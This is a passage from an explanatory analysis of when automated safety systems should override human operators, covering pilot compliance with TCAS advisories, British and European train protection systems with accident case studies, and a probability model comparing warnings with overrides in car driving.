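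Earlier American figures were no better. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13% of pilots' responses to RAs were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In 64% of cases, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they moved in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots in this last group may have been flying by sight under rules that made them responsible for avoiding other traffic.

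### Why a pilot survey gave a much lower figure

Eurocontrol's 2017 study estimated that pilots did not follow around 11% of RAs. It used an online survey of 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 had experienced at least one RA in the previous five years. Those who gave a number reported at least 2,048 RAs in total. Of the pilots surveyed, 194 said there had been at least one RA that they were unable to follow or did not follow precisely. Only 139 of them said how many, so Eurocontrol assumed that the others would have answered in the same proportions and estimated a total of 229, which is 11% of 2,048.

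The respondents were volunteers, many of them describing their own breaches of the rules, and Eurocontrol acknowledged that this could affect the count. They could also report only the breaches they had noticed. A pilot who began to climb after nine seconds, or climbed at 1,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500, would probably remember following the RA, but the radar study would class the response as too weak.

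The two results are closer than they look. Under Method B, about 10% of pilots either did not respond within eight seconds or went the wrong way, which is close to the survey's 11%. Data from 2011 that Eurocontrol also cites gave 11% for no reaction and 3% for the opposite one, with another 21% flying at the wrong vertical speed. It therefore seems likely that pilots plainly disregard something like one RA in ten and fly several more out of ten late or weakly. (The lowest estimates, of 1% to 4%, came from keyword searches of incident databases.)

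In practice, TCAS has less authority than the rule suggests. A regulator can give an automated system final authority, but when a human has to carry out its commands, the system still depends on that person choosing to follow them within a few seconds.

### Whether disobedience does harm

Michalski and Drozdowski could not measure how much danger these lapses cause, because radar data do not show how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS. In the closest encounters, vertical separation averaged 407 feet when pilots followed a descend command and 60 feet when they were classed as responding in the opposite direction, but the first average comes from four cases and the second from two. For aircraft told to stop climbing, the gaps under Method A were even larger after "opposite" responses than after correct ones, because many of the pilots classed as "opposite" had levelled off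 safely but a little late.

Serious incidents provide better evidence of harm. Eurocontrol reviewed 90 losses of separation in cruising airspace and put seven in its most severe category. In two of those seven, a crew had not flown the path TCAS commanded, and only luck prevented a collision.

The way TCAS chooses its commands also makes late responses risky. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot will wait five seconds and then accelerate steadily, and picks the direction that gives the larger vertical gap. It then selects the gentlest command in that direction that still provides the required separation. This avoids needlessly violent manoeuvres, but a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond may not achieve that separation, because the command was calculated for a five-second delay.

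The level-off commands weaken the BFU's argument that an RA shows the controller's separation to have failed. Drozdowski and Michalski describe a common case in which it has not failed. A controller correctly clears one aircraft to climb to a height 1,000 feet below another. The aircraft approaches that height so fast that TCAS, which has no information about the planned level-off, predicts a collision. The RA is unnecessary, but obeying it still makes sense because levelling off slightly early does little harm and the crew cannot be sure that the climb would have stopped in time. The rule therefore rests more on the difference in harm between obeying an unnecessary RA and ignoring a necessary one than on any assumption that the controller has failed.

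### Why pilots disregard RAs

The survey, unlike the radar study, looked at why pilots had not followed RAs. In more than 70% of the cases where they had no valid reason, the crew could see what they took to be the other aircraft. Eurocontrol gives the example of a business jet approaching an airport outside controlled airspace. Its crew saw a small Cessna ahead and ignored an RA to climb, without realising that the Cessna was also descending. The aircraft passed each other at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Eurocontrol estimates that following the RA would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

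Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with RAs at high altitude as well as at low altitude, where pilots commonly suppose that crews disregard them because other aircraft are easier to see. Being able to see the other aircraft therefore cannot fully explain poor compliance.

Some TCAS commands look wrong to pilots, such as a crossing RA, which is a command to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Eurocontrol describes a case in which TCAS commanded a Boeing 777 to descend through the altitude of a Cessna Citation climbing from below. The captain thought this would bring the aircraft closer together, and the crew did not respond, even when TCAS commanded a faster descent. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. In another case, a controller urgently told a Boeing 777 to descend, and soon afterwards TCAS commanded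 a crossing climb. As at Überlingen, the crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, and they kept descending for 19 seconds until the RA changed.

Pilots get little practice with RAs. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one RA for every 6,567 flight hours, and almost two-thirds of the pilots in Eurocontrol's survey had not had one in five years. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results, reports that training covers crossing commands only about 30% of the time. After the radar study first appeared, the international federations of pilots and controllers called the trend "alarming" and asked for more recurrent training, according to FlightGlobal. Training could help with unfamiliar commands, but it is less likely to help a pilot who knows the rule and is sure that the other aircraft is no threat.

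### Version 7.1

Engineers have tried to make TCAS instructions easier for pilots to follow, and to make the system less dependent on pilots following them. Version 7.1, which Europe later made mandatory, introduced two main changes.

The first concerned a confusing message. In version 7.0 the most common RA was "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which required the pilot to reduce the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet per minute. The message did not specify the direction of the adjustment, and Eurocontrol found many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off". The change appears to have worked. Using Method B, Michalski and Drozdowski found only one opposite response among 759 level-off commands, although nobody has applied that method to the old message for comparison.

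The other change dealt with the fault that had kept TCAS from reversing its commands at Überlingen. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is responding. If one is not, TCAS reverses the command to the crew that is obeying and gives the other crew a command that matches what its aircraft is already doing. It does this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first RA, so that pilots have had time to comply. At least four seconds must also remain before the closest approach, so that a new command can still have an effect. TCAS can also reverse its command when the other aircraft has no TCAS.

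With this change, TCAS no longer depends on both crews obeying, but the crew that does obey must follow two RAs and respond to the second within two and a half seconds. The radar study contains only five cases in which a second RA reversed the first and lasted long enough to assess, and pilots flew the second RA as commanded in two of them.

### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Airbus has gone further with a function that flies the RA through the autopilot, so the crew no longer has to disconnect the autopilot and find the right vertical speed by hand. This changes TCAS from a warning system into a soft override, because the aircraft now follows the RA unless the crew disagrees and disconnects the autopilot.

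Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre suits the most common failures in the radar data. By Method B, 31% of responses after eight seconds were in the right direction but too weak, and an autopilot does not respond late or climb too slowly. In Eurocontrol's 2017 study, the only safeguard on the flight deck that could limit the harm when a crew fails to follow an RA correctly was a system in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre or the instruments guide the pilot through it. The study also considered a function that would make many RAs unnecessary. After a traffic advisory, the autopilot would slow the aircraft's climb or descent as it neared its assigned height, so TCAS would be less likely to predict a collision.

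An autopilot does less to stop pilots from deliberately refusing a TCAS command. Pilots may let it fly a manoeuvre that looks sensible but take over when it seems to be carrying them towards the other aircraft, as can happen in a crossing climb. If they do, automation helps least with the commands that crews already distrust, unless the designer also prevents crews from disconnecting it.

An autopilot that follows resolution advisories automatically could also carry out a mistaken one more faithfully than a pilot would. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that false data could then cause hazardous oscillations or confuse the crew about what the autopilot is doing.

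### Where the rule gives no protection

The rule applies only when TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), and TCAS issues none near the ground. Eurocontrol lists the heights below which TCAS stops issuing particular commands: about 1,550 feet above the ground for an increased descent, 1,100 feet for any descent, and 1,000 feet for all RAs. Each limit shifts by 100 feet depending on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, which keeps commands from repeatedly switching on and off. Because of these limits, TCAS misses some necessary interventions, but it also avoids wrong ones, such as a mistaken order to descend at 500 feet, which could be fatal.

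The consequences of that choice became visible on 29 January 2025, when a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Its final report followed in February 2026. The causes it lists include the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026).

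The jet's TCAS worked as designed. In a simulation that the NTSB (2026) presented at its board meeting, the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no RA, because the jet was too low. Crews should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Its crew, wearing night vision goggles, believed that they had the jet in sight. The same kind of confidence leads pilots to ignore RAs, and this case supports ICAO's refusal to make an exception for pilots who believe they can see the other aircraft. AVweb also reports that investigators think versions of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, could have significantly reduced the risk.

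In March 2025, pilots at Washington received false resolution advisories (RAs). The rule has no exception for an RA that seems false, and crews can seldom confirm within five seconds that one is. Obeying a false RA usually does little harm, but near a busy airport an unnecessary climb can disrupt an approach or bring the aircraft closer to other traffic. Repeated false alarms can also make crews hesitate when a real one comes, and Eurocontrol lists doubts about an RA's credibility among the factors that affect whether pilots follow it.

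Someone could also cause false RAs deliberately. TCAS relies on radio signals that carry no proof of who sent them, and the 2026 security survey describes both TCAS and ACAS X as vulnerable to spoofed signals for that reason. Requiring pilots to obey RAs immediately makes this weakness more serious, because they must also act on an RA caused by a false signal.

Pilots can still defend against false TCAS commands by turning commands off. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites a simulator study in which crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to switch it to traffic advisories only, or to standby. The advisory-only mode stops real commands as well as false ones, and other aircraft's TCAS stops coordinating with the aircraft and treats it as if it had no TCAS. Some airliners fly in this mode even without an attack. Over 14 days in Europe,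 Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 of 122,068 airline flights in advisory-only mode for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet, most of them probably because the crew had selected the wrong setting. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was not working at all.

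## Automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) applies the brakes itself, whereas TCAS relies on the pilot to carry out its commands. ATP's task is also simpler, because a train driver controls only how fast the train moves along a fixed line.

### The braking curve

To stop a train before a red signal, a computer on board needs two quantities: the distance d to the stopping point, and the assured deceleration b, which is the rate of slowing that the brakes can reliably achieve. A train braking steadily from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. It can stop in time only if this is no greater than d, so its highest safe speed is

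v = √(2bd)

If a train brakes at a rate b of 0.7 m/s², its highest safe speed at 1,000 m from the signal is √(2 × 0.7 × 1,000), or 37.4 m/s, which is about 135 km/h. At 500 m it is about 95 km/h, and at 100 m about 43 km/h. Plotted against distance, these speeds form the braking curve. If the train's speed rises above the curve, the computer applies the brakes. If the train must slow to a speed limit u instead of stopping, its highest safe speed is √(u² + 2bd), where d is the distance to the start of the limit.

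Real systems also allow for the time the brakes take to act. At 135 km/h, a train travels 75 m during a two-second delay. A downhill slope of 1 in 100 reduces the deceleration b by about 0.1 m/s², which lowers the safe speed at 1,000 m to about 125 km/h. Engineers therefore assume weaker brakes than a train normally has, and accept that the system will sometimes brake earlier than necessary.

A train travelling at 125 mph needs about two miles to stop, according to Stanton and Walker in *Exploring the Psychological Factors involved in the Ladbroke Grove Rail Accident*. Drivers therefore usually start braking for a signal before they can see it, relying on earlier signals and their knowledge of the route. On British main lines, a double yellow signal is a preliminary caution, and a single yellow means that the next signal is likely to be red. A driver who misses or forgets a yellow may see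 the red too late to stop.

### AWS, TPWS and continuous supervision

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) alerts the driver about 200 yards before a signal, with a chime in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it shows caution or stop. If the driver does not press a button within six seconds of the horn, the brakes come on. Pressing the button silences the horn and leaves a visual reminder. AWS is a soft override because the driver can prevent automatic braking with one press. It does not check whether the driver slows down afterward, and the horn is the same for yellow and red signals. Drivers pass many yellow signals and correctly cancel the horn at each, so the press that prevents braking becomes routine.

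The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) can brake a train at selected places. Transmitters on the track at a red signal trigger the brakes of any train that passes over them. A pair of transmitters further back acts as a speed trap. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. With the transmitters 20 m apart and a timer of one second, for example, the system would brake any train travelling faster than 72 km/h. The driver cannot cancel the braking.

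TPWS reduces the danger when trains pass red signals but does not stop them from doing so, as the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), explains in *Signals passed at danger*. Most signals have a clear stretch of track beyond them, called the overlap, which is usually 183 m long. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 58 km/h. A faster train has to start braking before the signal, which is why TPWS needs the speed trap.

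Full ATP calculates the braking curve continuously. The European Train Control System (ETCS) and Positive Train Control (PTC) in the United States work this way. Track equipment or a radio link sends the train its permitted distance and speed, and an onboard computer compares these with the train's actual position and speed. A driver who cancels a warning and speeds up again will still trigger the brakes.

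### Four accidents

At Southall on 19 September 1997, the driver of a high-speed train from Swansea to London missed two caution signals and passed a red one, and his train hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died and 139 were injured, according to RailStaff's *Risk from trains passing red signals has been cut by 90%* (2017). The driver had been attending to his bag. The train's Automatic Warning System (AWS) was faulty and switched off, so no horn sounded, and its automatic train protection (ATP), part of a trial on that line, was not in use. ATP would have stopped the train, and a working AWS would probably have alerted the driver to the caution signals. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) might not have been enough, because a train running at up to 125 mph needs far more room to stop than a speed trap near the signal provides.

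On 5 October 1999, a commuter train left London's Paddington station and approached a double yellow, a single yellow and a red signal in turn. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn sounded before each, and the driver cancelled it each time. He braked briefly after the double yellow. After the single yellow, when he should have been slowing to a stop, he let the train coast for about 30 seconds. He cancelled the horn for the red signal and about two seconds later selected full power. The train was travelling at nearly 50 mph when he applied the emergency brake, and five seconds later it hit an oncoming express at Ladbroke Grove. The crash killed 31 people, including both drivers.

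The public inquiry had no doubt that the driver believed the signal allowed him to proceed, but it could not fully explain why he believed this. Stanton and Walker suggest that he forgot the earlier caution signal, wrongly believed he had set a switch that would have cut the power, and attributed the last horn to something other than the red signal. Two speed restriction signs stood just ahead of that signal. This is a reconstruction, since nobody could ask the driver, but it shows how an ambiguous warning can reinforce a driver's mistaken belief. ATP would have stopped the train before the signal. TPWS would have let it pass the signal at about 38 mph and then stopped it a little over 200 m beyond, several hundred metres short of the collision point.

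In 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. US investigators concluded that text messages had distracted the driver. The train had no equipment that would brake automatically for a red signal. Evans's 2013 review, *The economics of railway safety*, classes the accident as one that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented.

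In 2013, a Spanish express derailed near Santiago de Compostela after entering a curve at about 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The crash killed 79 people, according to Statista's *EU Train Accident Deaths Continue To Decline*. The driver had been on the telephone to the conductor and had lost track of where he was. ETCS protected the new high-speed line but ended a few kilometres before the curve, and the operator had switched off the equipment on this type of train. An older Spanish system could brake for signals, but nobody had set it to enforce the limit at the curve. ETCS would have prevented the derailment if it had covered the curve and been switched on. Slowing from 200 to 80 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 1,850 m, so ETCS would have applied the brakes well before the curve. Even the older system could have braked the train in time with a transmitter in the right place.

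None of the four drivers had weighed the danger and decided to continue. Each would presumably have agreed with the machine if he had understood his situation. At Ladbroke Grove an override would have blocked the driver's selection of full power, but he would not have defended that action. Southall and Santiago show that railways can own the right equipment and still have an accident because it is switched off or its coverage ends too soon.

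### Why Britain rejected ATP in 1995

British Rail, the former national operator, planned in the late 1980s to install ATP on the whole network and set up two pilot projects. These worked technically, but by 1994 the expected benefits looked small compared with the cost. Evans compares the ATP appraisal with later ones of TPWS and PTC, each covering 20 years. The last row is calculated from his figures.

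| | ATP, Britain | TPWS, Britain | PTC, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of | 1994 | 2002 | about 2009 |
| Cost | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Official value of preventing one death | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6.0m |
| Benefit for each pound or dollar spent | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
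| Net cost per equivalent death prevented | about £14m | about £11m | about $165m |

An equivalent death is one death, or a number of injuries that together count as one death. For ATP, dividing £25 million by £0.784 million, the amount the government was normally prepared to pay to prevent a death, gives about 32 equivalent deaths prevented. The cost after subtracting the savings on damage was £450 million, or about £14 million per equivalent death prevented, which was 18 times the normal amount.

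The safety regulator told the transport minister that ATP was not "reasonably practicable", the standard in British safety law, and that other investments would save more lives for the same money. In March 1995 the minister rejected ATP but asked the railways to develop a less comprehensive system, which became TPWS. TPWS was attractive because it needs equipment only at selected places, whereas ATP supervises trains along the whole line.

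The table does not show that TPWS was cheaper, because its two columns use different prices and methods. The ATP appraisal discounted future benefits at 8% a year, so a death prevented in the twentieth year counted for only about a fifth of one prevented immediately. The TPWS appraisal did not discount at all, so comparing £14 million for ATP with £11 million for TPWS exaggerates the advantage of TPWS. However, Evans thinks the 1994 estimate of ATP's cost was too low, which would understate that advantage.

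TPWS also failed the usual test of value for money, but Parliament passed regulations that required it anyway, and the railways installed it in 2002 and 2003. After Chatsworth, the US Congress similarly ordered railways to install PTC by the end of 2015, although the safety benefits were worth only about a twentieth of the cost.

The appraisers did not dispute that ATP would do better than a driver who is about to pass a red signal. They rated it poor value for money because drivers so rarely make that mistake and because equipping every line and train is expensive. Evans and a colleague also examined whether its cost could make travel more dangerous by raising fares and causing passengers to switch to cars. They found the effect on overall safety would be small.

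### What the accident statistics show

Railway engineers call passing a red signal without permission a SPAD, short for signal passed at danger. Evans found that SPADs caused 40% of the serious European train accidents he studied in 1990–1999, but only 21% in 2010–2019. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that he credits the spread of train protection for this fall. He reasons that the accidents it prevents became a smaller share of the total as more railways installed it. A medical paper on a rail disaster in India, *Experience of personnel involved in dead body management at an apex institute*, quotes his more cautious wording, that the fall "may be due to" train protection.

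The change in share matters because accidents of every kind were becoming rarer. PACTS, the British parliamentary advisory council for transport safety, summarises a working paper in which Evans estimates that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 to 2019, or about two-thirds in 20 years. If the SPAD share fell from 40% to 21% in that time, SPAD accidents fell by about 83% and all others by about 58%. Better track, signalling, rolling stock and management presumably explain much of the decline in both groups, and train protection is a plausible explanation for the difference.

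The same working paper, however, concluded that the mix of causes seemed unchanged over the long term and that safety had improved across the board. Both readings are possible because a few accidents can change the percentages considerably. Europe had only six fatal collisions or derailments in 2016 and two in 2019. In Evans's earlier data, SPADs accounted for 35 of 86 fatal accidents with a known cause in the 1990s (41%) and 26 of 81 in 2000–2010 (32%). This apparently gradual decline fits the slow spread of train protection, but it would also fit gradual improvements in driver training.

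Britain seems to offer a clearer before-and-after comparison because it installed TPWS on most of its network within two years, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of TPWS. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counts four fatal accidents that ATP could have prevented in 1992–2001 and none in 2002–2019, when the earlier rate per train-kilometre would have produced about nine. Fatal accidents that ATP could not have prevented also fell, from five to two, when the earlier rate would have produced about 11. Something other than TPWS was therefore making British railways much safer at the same time.

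Near misses are more informative because there are many more of them. The regulator, ORR, ranks each SPAD by how serious its consequences could have been, and found that the total risk fell by about 80% between March 2001 and September 2006. It credits TPWS together with other measures, including the withdrawal of old Mark 1 coaches and a better understanding of why drivers make mistakes. New coaches can make a collision less deadly, but TPWS stops trains after a red signal, and ORR says it has prevented a number of potential collisions. TPWS probably produced a substantial part of the fall in risk, though the published figure does not separate its effect from that of the other measures.

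The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the industry's safety body, writes in *Signals Passed at Danger* that the decline in risk from signals passed at danger (SPADs) has levelled off over the past 10 to 15 years. It thinks drivers may be near the limit of human performance, and it expects no further large reduction without technology such as ETCS. British trains passed 306 signals at danger in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before, according to RSSB, while ORR describes the number of high-risk events as relatively stable. In Belgium, where ETCS covers most lines, The Brussels Times reports 51 SPADs among 1.5 million trains in 2024 (*Over 50 trains ran a red light on Belgian railways last year*, 2025). Only 14 of the 51 trains reached the point where they could have met another, and none caused an accident.

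American figures are also encouraging but provide little evidence about PTC in particular. Transportation Today's *FRA* reports that accidents involving human factors fell by nearly 20% in 2025, but equipment-caused accidents fell by 12% as well, and PTC had already been operating for several years.

ETCS coverage in Europe is uneven. In 2025 it covered all lines in Luxembourg and 90.3% in Belgium, but only 3.2% in Germany, according to EU Reporter's *EU railways* (2026). These figures understate Germany's protection because they exclude the older national systems that many countries have. In 2009 Germany reported some form of ATP on 90% of its track. The figure for the United Kingdom, which had chosen TPWS, was 4.2%.

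### Why the case for override is strong on railways

A train moves in one dimension, so automatic train protection (ATP) does not have to select between turning, climbing and braking. It needs only the train's position, speed and braking power, and the limit ahead, and does not have to detect pedestrians or predict what the driver will do. In most cases a person has already set the limit. A red signal means that a signaller, or the interlocking equipment that keeps trains on separate routes, has determined that the train must stop, and ATP enforces that decision. Unlike the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen, the driver has no conflicting instruction to follow.

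A stopped train is safe as long as the railway protects it from the train behind, so a wrong intervention usually does less harm than a correct one prevents.

That protection failed near Elstow, south of Bedford, on 19 June 2026. A fault in a London-bound train's AWS equipment applied the emergency brake and stopped the train unexpectedly. A second train then passed two yellow signals and a red one and ran into it at about 49 mph, according to Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official findings. The collision killed the second train's driver and injured 162 people. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the second train passed the red signal at 58 mph, then accelerated, and braked only 10 seconds before the impact.

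The unwanted stop put a stationary train where the next driver may not have expected one, but the collision was still avoidable because the signals behind the train were there to protect it. The drivers' union Aslef says that TPWS was missing from that part of the line and would have prevented the collision, according to the Morning Star, a British newspaper. This is plausible, because a train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 58 mph stops in about 480 m, so braking at the signal would have been enough if the stationary train was further away than that.

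Elstow also shows the weakness of protecting only selected places. Engineers fitted TPWS mainly at signals that guard junctions, where trains can cross each other's paths, as they did at Southall and Ladbroke Grove. At Elstow, one train ran into another ahead of it on the same track. Evans lists eight fatal British accidents of that kind between 1967 and 2019, all of them before 1987. That record made ordinary stretches of line look like a low priority, but another such accident was still possible.

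### Where train protection fails

Railways need some way to isolate a faulty protection system, or a single failed component could strand a train and block the line. But an isolated system gives no protection, and the crashes at Southall and Santiago show the danger of letting trains continue at full speed without another safeguard.

Drivers can also defeat the protection after it has worked. Once TPWS has stopped a train, the driver can release the brakes after about a minute. The rules require the driver to call the signaller first, but some drivers have thought the train stopped because they responded late to an AWS warning, so they reset the system and carried on past the red signal. ETCS makes this harder because it continues to supervise the train after it moves off.

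False warnings weaken the system more gradually. In 2023/24 railway staff reported faulty AWS magnets that set off the horn when there was no danger ahead, in some cases for months. Engineers classify such a fault as safe because it doesn't suppress necessary warnings. But according to RSSB's *Train operations*, staff feared that drivers were getting used to false warnings.

The braking curve is also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Suppose the computer assumes a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², but wet leaves on the rails reduce the actual figure to 0.3 m/s². A train that begins braking from 135 km/h at 1,000 m will still be moving at about 102 km/h when it reaches the stopping point, and ATP cannot increase the grip between wheel and rail. RAIB's *Report 08/2026* (2026) describes a collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig in Wales on 21 October 2024, on a single-track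 line with passing loops. One passenger died. The line had ETCS, but RSSB notes that the rails were slippery.

Errors about the track ahead can be just as dangerous. In 2009, the Washington Metro's equipment failed to detect a stationary train, and the automatic control drove another train into it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) is examining an ETCS fault that occurred near Welshpool on 15 September 2026. RAIB classes it as a "wrong side failure", a fault that reduces protection instead of stopping trains.

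Many accidents have causes that ATP does not address, such as broken rails, faulty points or obstacles on the line. ATP could have prevented 32 of the 81 fatal British collisions, derailments and overruns that Evans lists from 1967 to 2019. Most people killed on railways die in other ways. The European Union recorded 750 railway deaths in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). Almost two-thirds of those killed were people on the tracks without permission, and another quarter died at level crossings. ATP cannot detect a person on the line, and even if it could, a train at full speed could seldom stop in time.

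## When overriding the operator prevents more harm than warning them

The case for override is strong on railways, where an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Cars and aircraft require a closer comparison between overriding the operator and warning them. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two using a probability model of their two driving situations: the distracted driver who has not braked, and the driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car.

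### Inagaki and Sheridan's model

In the braking case, the traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking action (A) or not (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's conclusion, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies unsafe traffic as unsafe. The computer checks the traffic first. If it concludes "U", it checks the driver, and it gives help only if it concludes "NA".

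Suppose the car ahead has slowed sharply and the driver has not reacted. For a warning to prevent the accident, the computer must judge the traffic correctly, judge the driver correctly, and then get a response:

P(warning prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver brakes | warning)

Automatic braking does not need the response:

P(braking prevents accident) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.6, for example, the warning prevents 56% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. The third probability cannot exceed 1, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as the warning.

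When the traffic is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the computer gives wrong help with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). This probability is the same whether the computer is designed to warn or to brake, because the same misjudgement triggers both responses. But a driver can ignore a false warning, while false braking risks a collision from behind.

For a lane change, the computer first judges whether the driver wants to change lanes, then whether the next lane is occupied. A warning prevents the accident with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning), and a hard override again removes the last factor. If the computer wrongly concludes that the next lane is occupied, the override prevents a safe lane change. If it wrongly concludes that the driver wants to change lanes, the override may be less of a nuisance than the warning, because a driver who is not turning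 the wheel will hear a false alarm but will not notice that the computer has blocked the wheel.

### How drivers reacted in a simulator

According to Inagaki and Sheridan, drivers in their group's simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a hard override that blocked a lane change. Inagaki and Itoh (2006) give figures for one such experiment in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*. Ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated expressway while doing mental arithmetic aloud, which reduced their attention to the traffic. In one scenario, a lane closure forced them to move over just as a faster car was passing through their blind spot. In another, a faster car cut in ahead of them and braked. Each driver met each danger twice with each kind of help, giving 20 encounters for each combination of danger and help.

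| Crashes in 20 encounters | No help | Warning | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a faster car | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Another car cutting in | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The drivers rated the warning and the override about equally effective in both scenarios. They found the steering override significantly less acceptable than the warning, but there was no significant difference in acceptability between automatic braking and the warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was preferable for the lane change and that automatic braking was preferable when a car cut in.

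The lane-change result does not fit the model, in which an override can never do worse than a warning. Three crashes against one could easily be chance. But the model also assumes that an override based on a correct judgement always succeeds, and it may fail if the driver resists. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, cite earlier work in which many collisions occurred when drivers misunderstood a steering intervention and came into conflict with it. In their own study, 42 drivers used an adaptive collision avoidance system in a simulator over a month. Collisions fell significantly when drivers first used it, and the drivers' trust, understanding and driving improved further with practice and training.

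All ten students in the 2006 experiment drove without help first, so some of the improvement over unaided driving may have come from practice. The students disliked the steering override even though the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver, and they would presumably have disliked it more if it had made mistakes.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they want to do. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, report slightly differently that participants accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. A clear announcement could solve the problem if it is surprise, but will not help much if drivers object to the prohibition itself. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that warnings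 sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, but that drivers could also reduce the benefit of a soft override by reasoning wrongly under uncertainty.

### A decision rule

The model gives the probability of each outcome but not its cost. The rule below adds costs. It is an extension of Inagaki and Sheridan's model and does not come from their paper. The override does better than the warning when

u·d·(1−c)·L > (1−u)·f·(1−w)·F

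| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Chance that the operator's course is unsafe | 0.001 |
| d | Chance that the machine detects an unsafe course | 0.99 |
| c | Chance that the operator heeds a correct warning | 0.6 |
| L | Cost of the accident | 100 |
| f | Chance that the machine takes a safe course for an unsafe one | 0.01 |
| w | Chance that the operator heeds a false warning | 0.4 |
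| F | Cost of blocking a correct action | 1 or 100 |

The left side is the additional harm that an override prevents compared with a warning. It covers cases in which the course is unsafe, the machine detects this, and the operator would have ignored a warning. The right side is the additional harm that an override causes compared with a warning. It covers cases in which the course is safe, the machine wrongly judges it unsafe, and the operator would have ignored the warning and carried on. The rule assumes that an unsafe course leads to an accident unless somebody or something corrects it.

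With F = 1, the left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.006, so overriding prevents more harm than warning. With F = 100, the right side rises to 0.60 and warning becomes the better choice. Overriding would then be better only if f fell below about 0.0007, which would require false detections to be about 15 times rarer.

The totals for 100,000 occasions also show how both designs compare with having no machine. The table adds an intermediate case, F = 10.

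| In 100,000 occasions | No machine | Warning | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | about 41 | 1 |
| Correct actions blocked or abandoned | 0 | about 400 | 999 |
| Total cost if F = 1 | 10,000 | about 4,460 | about 1,100 |
| Total cost if F = 10 | 10,000 | about 8,060 | about 10,090 |
| Total cost if F = 100 | 10,000 | about 44,000 | about 100,000 |

The override is by far the best choice when each wrong intervention does little harm, even though it makes ten of them for every correct one. When the harm per mistake rises to F = 10, the warning is best. At F = 100, the operator is better off with no machine, because even the false warnings that people heed do more harm than the correct ones prevent.

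The warning prevents more harm at F = 10 because operators heed 60% of correct warnings but only 40% of false ones. If c and w were equal, the terms (1−c) and (1−w) would cancel, and overriding would prevent more harm than warning whenever it was better than having no machine. The case for letting operators decide therefore depends on whether they can tell a correct alarm from a false one in the time available. After Überlingen, the BFU remarked that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS can give, which implies that pilots cannot tell the difference.

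### Why a safe state can matter more than accuracy

The false-detection rate f and the harm F of a wrong intervention appear in the rule only as a product. Making wrong interventions a hundred times less harmful therefore has the same effect on the rule as making them a hundred times rarer.

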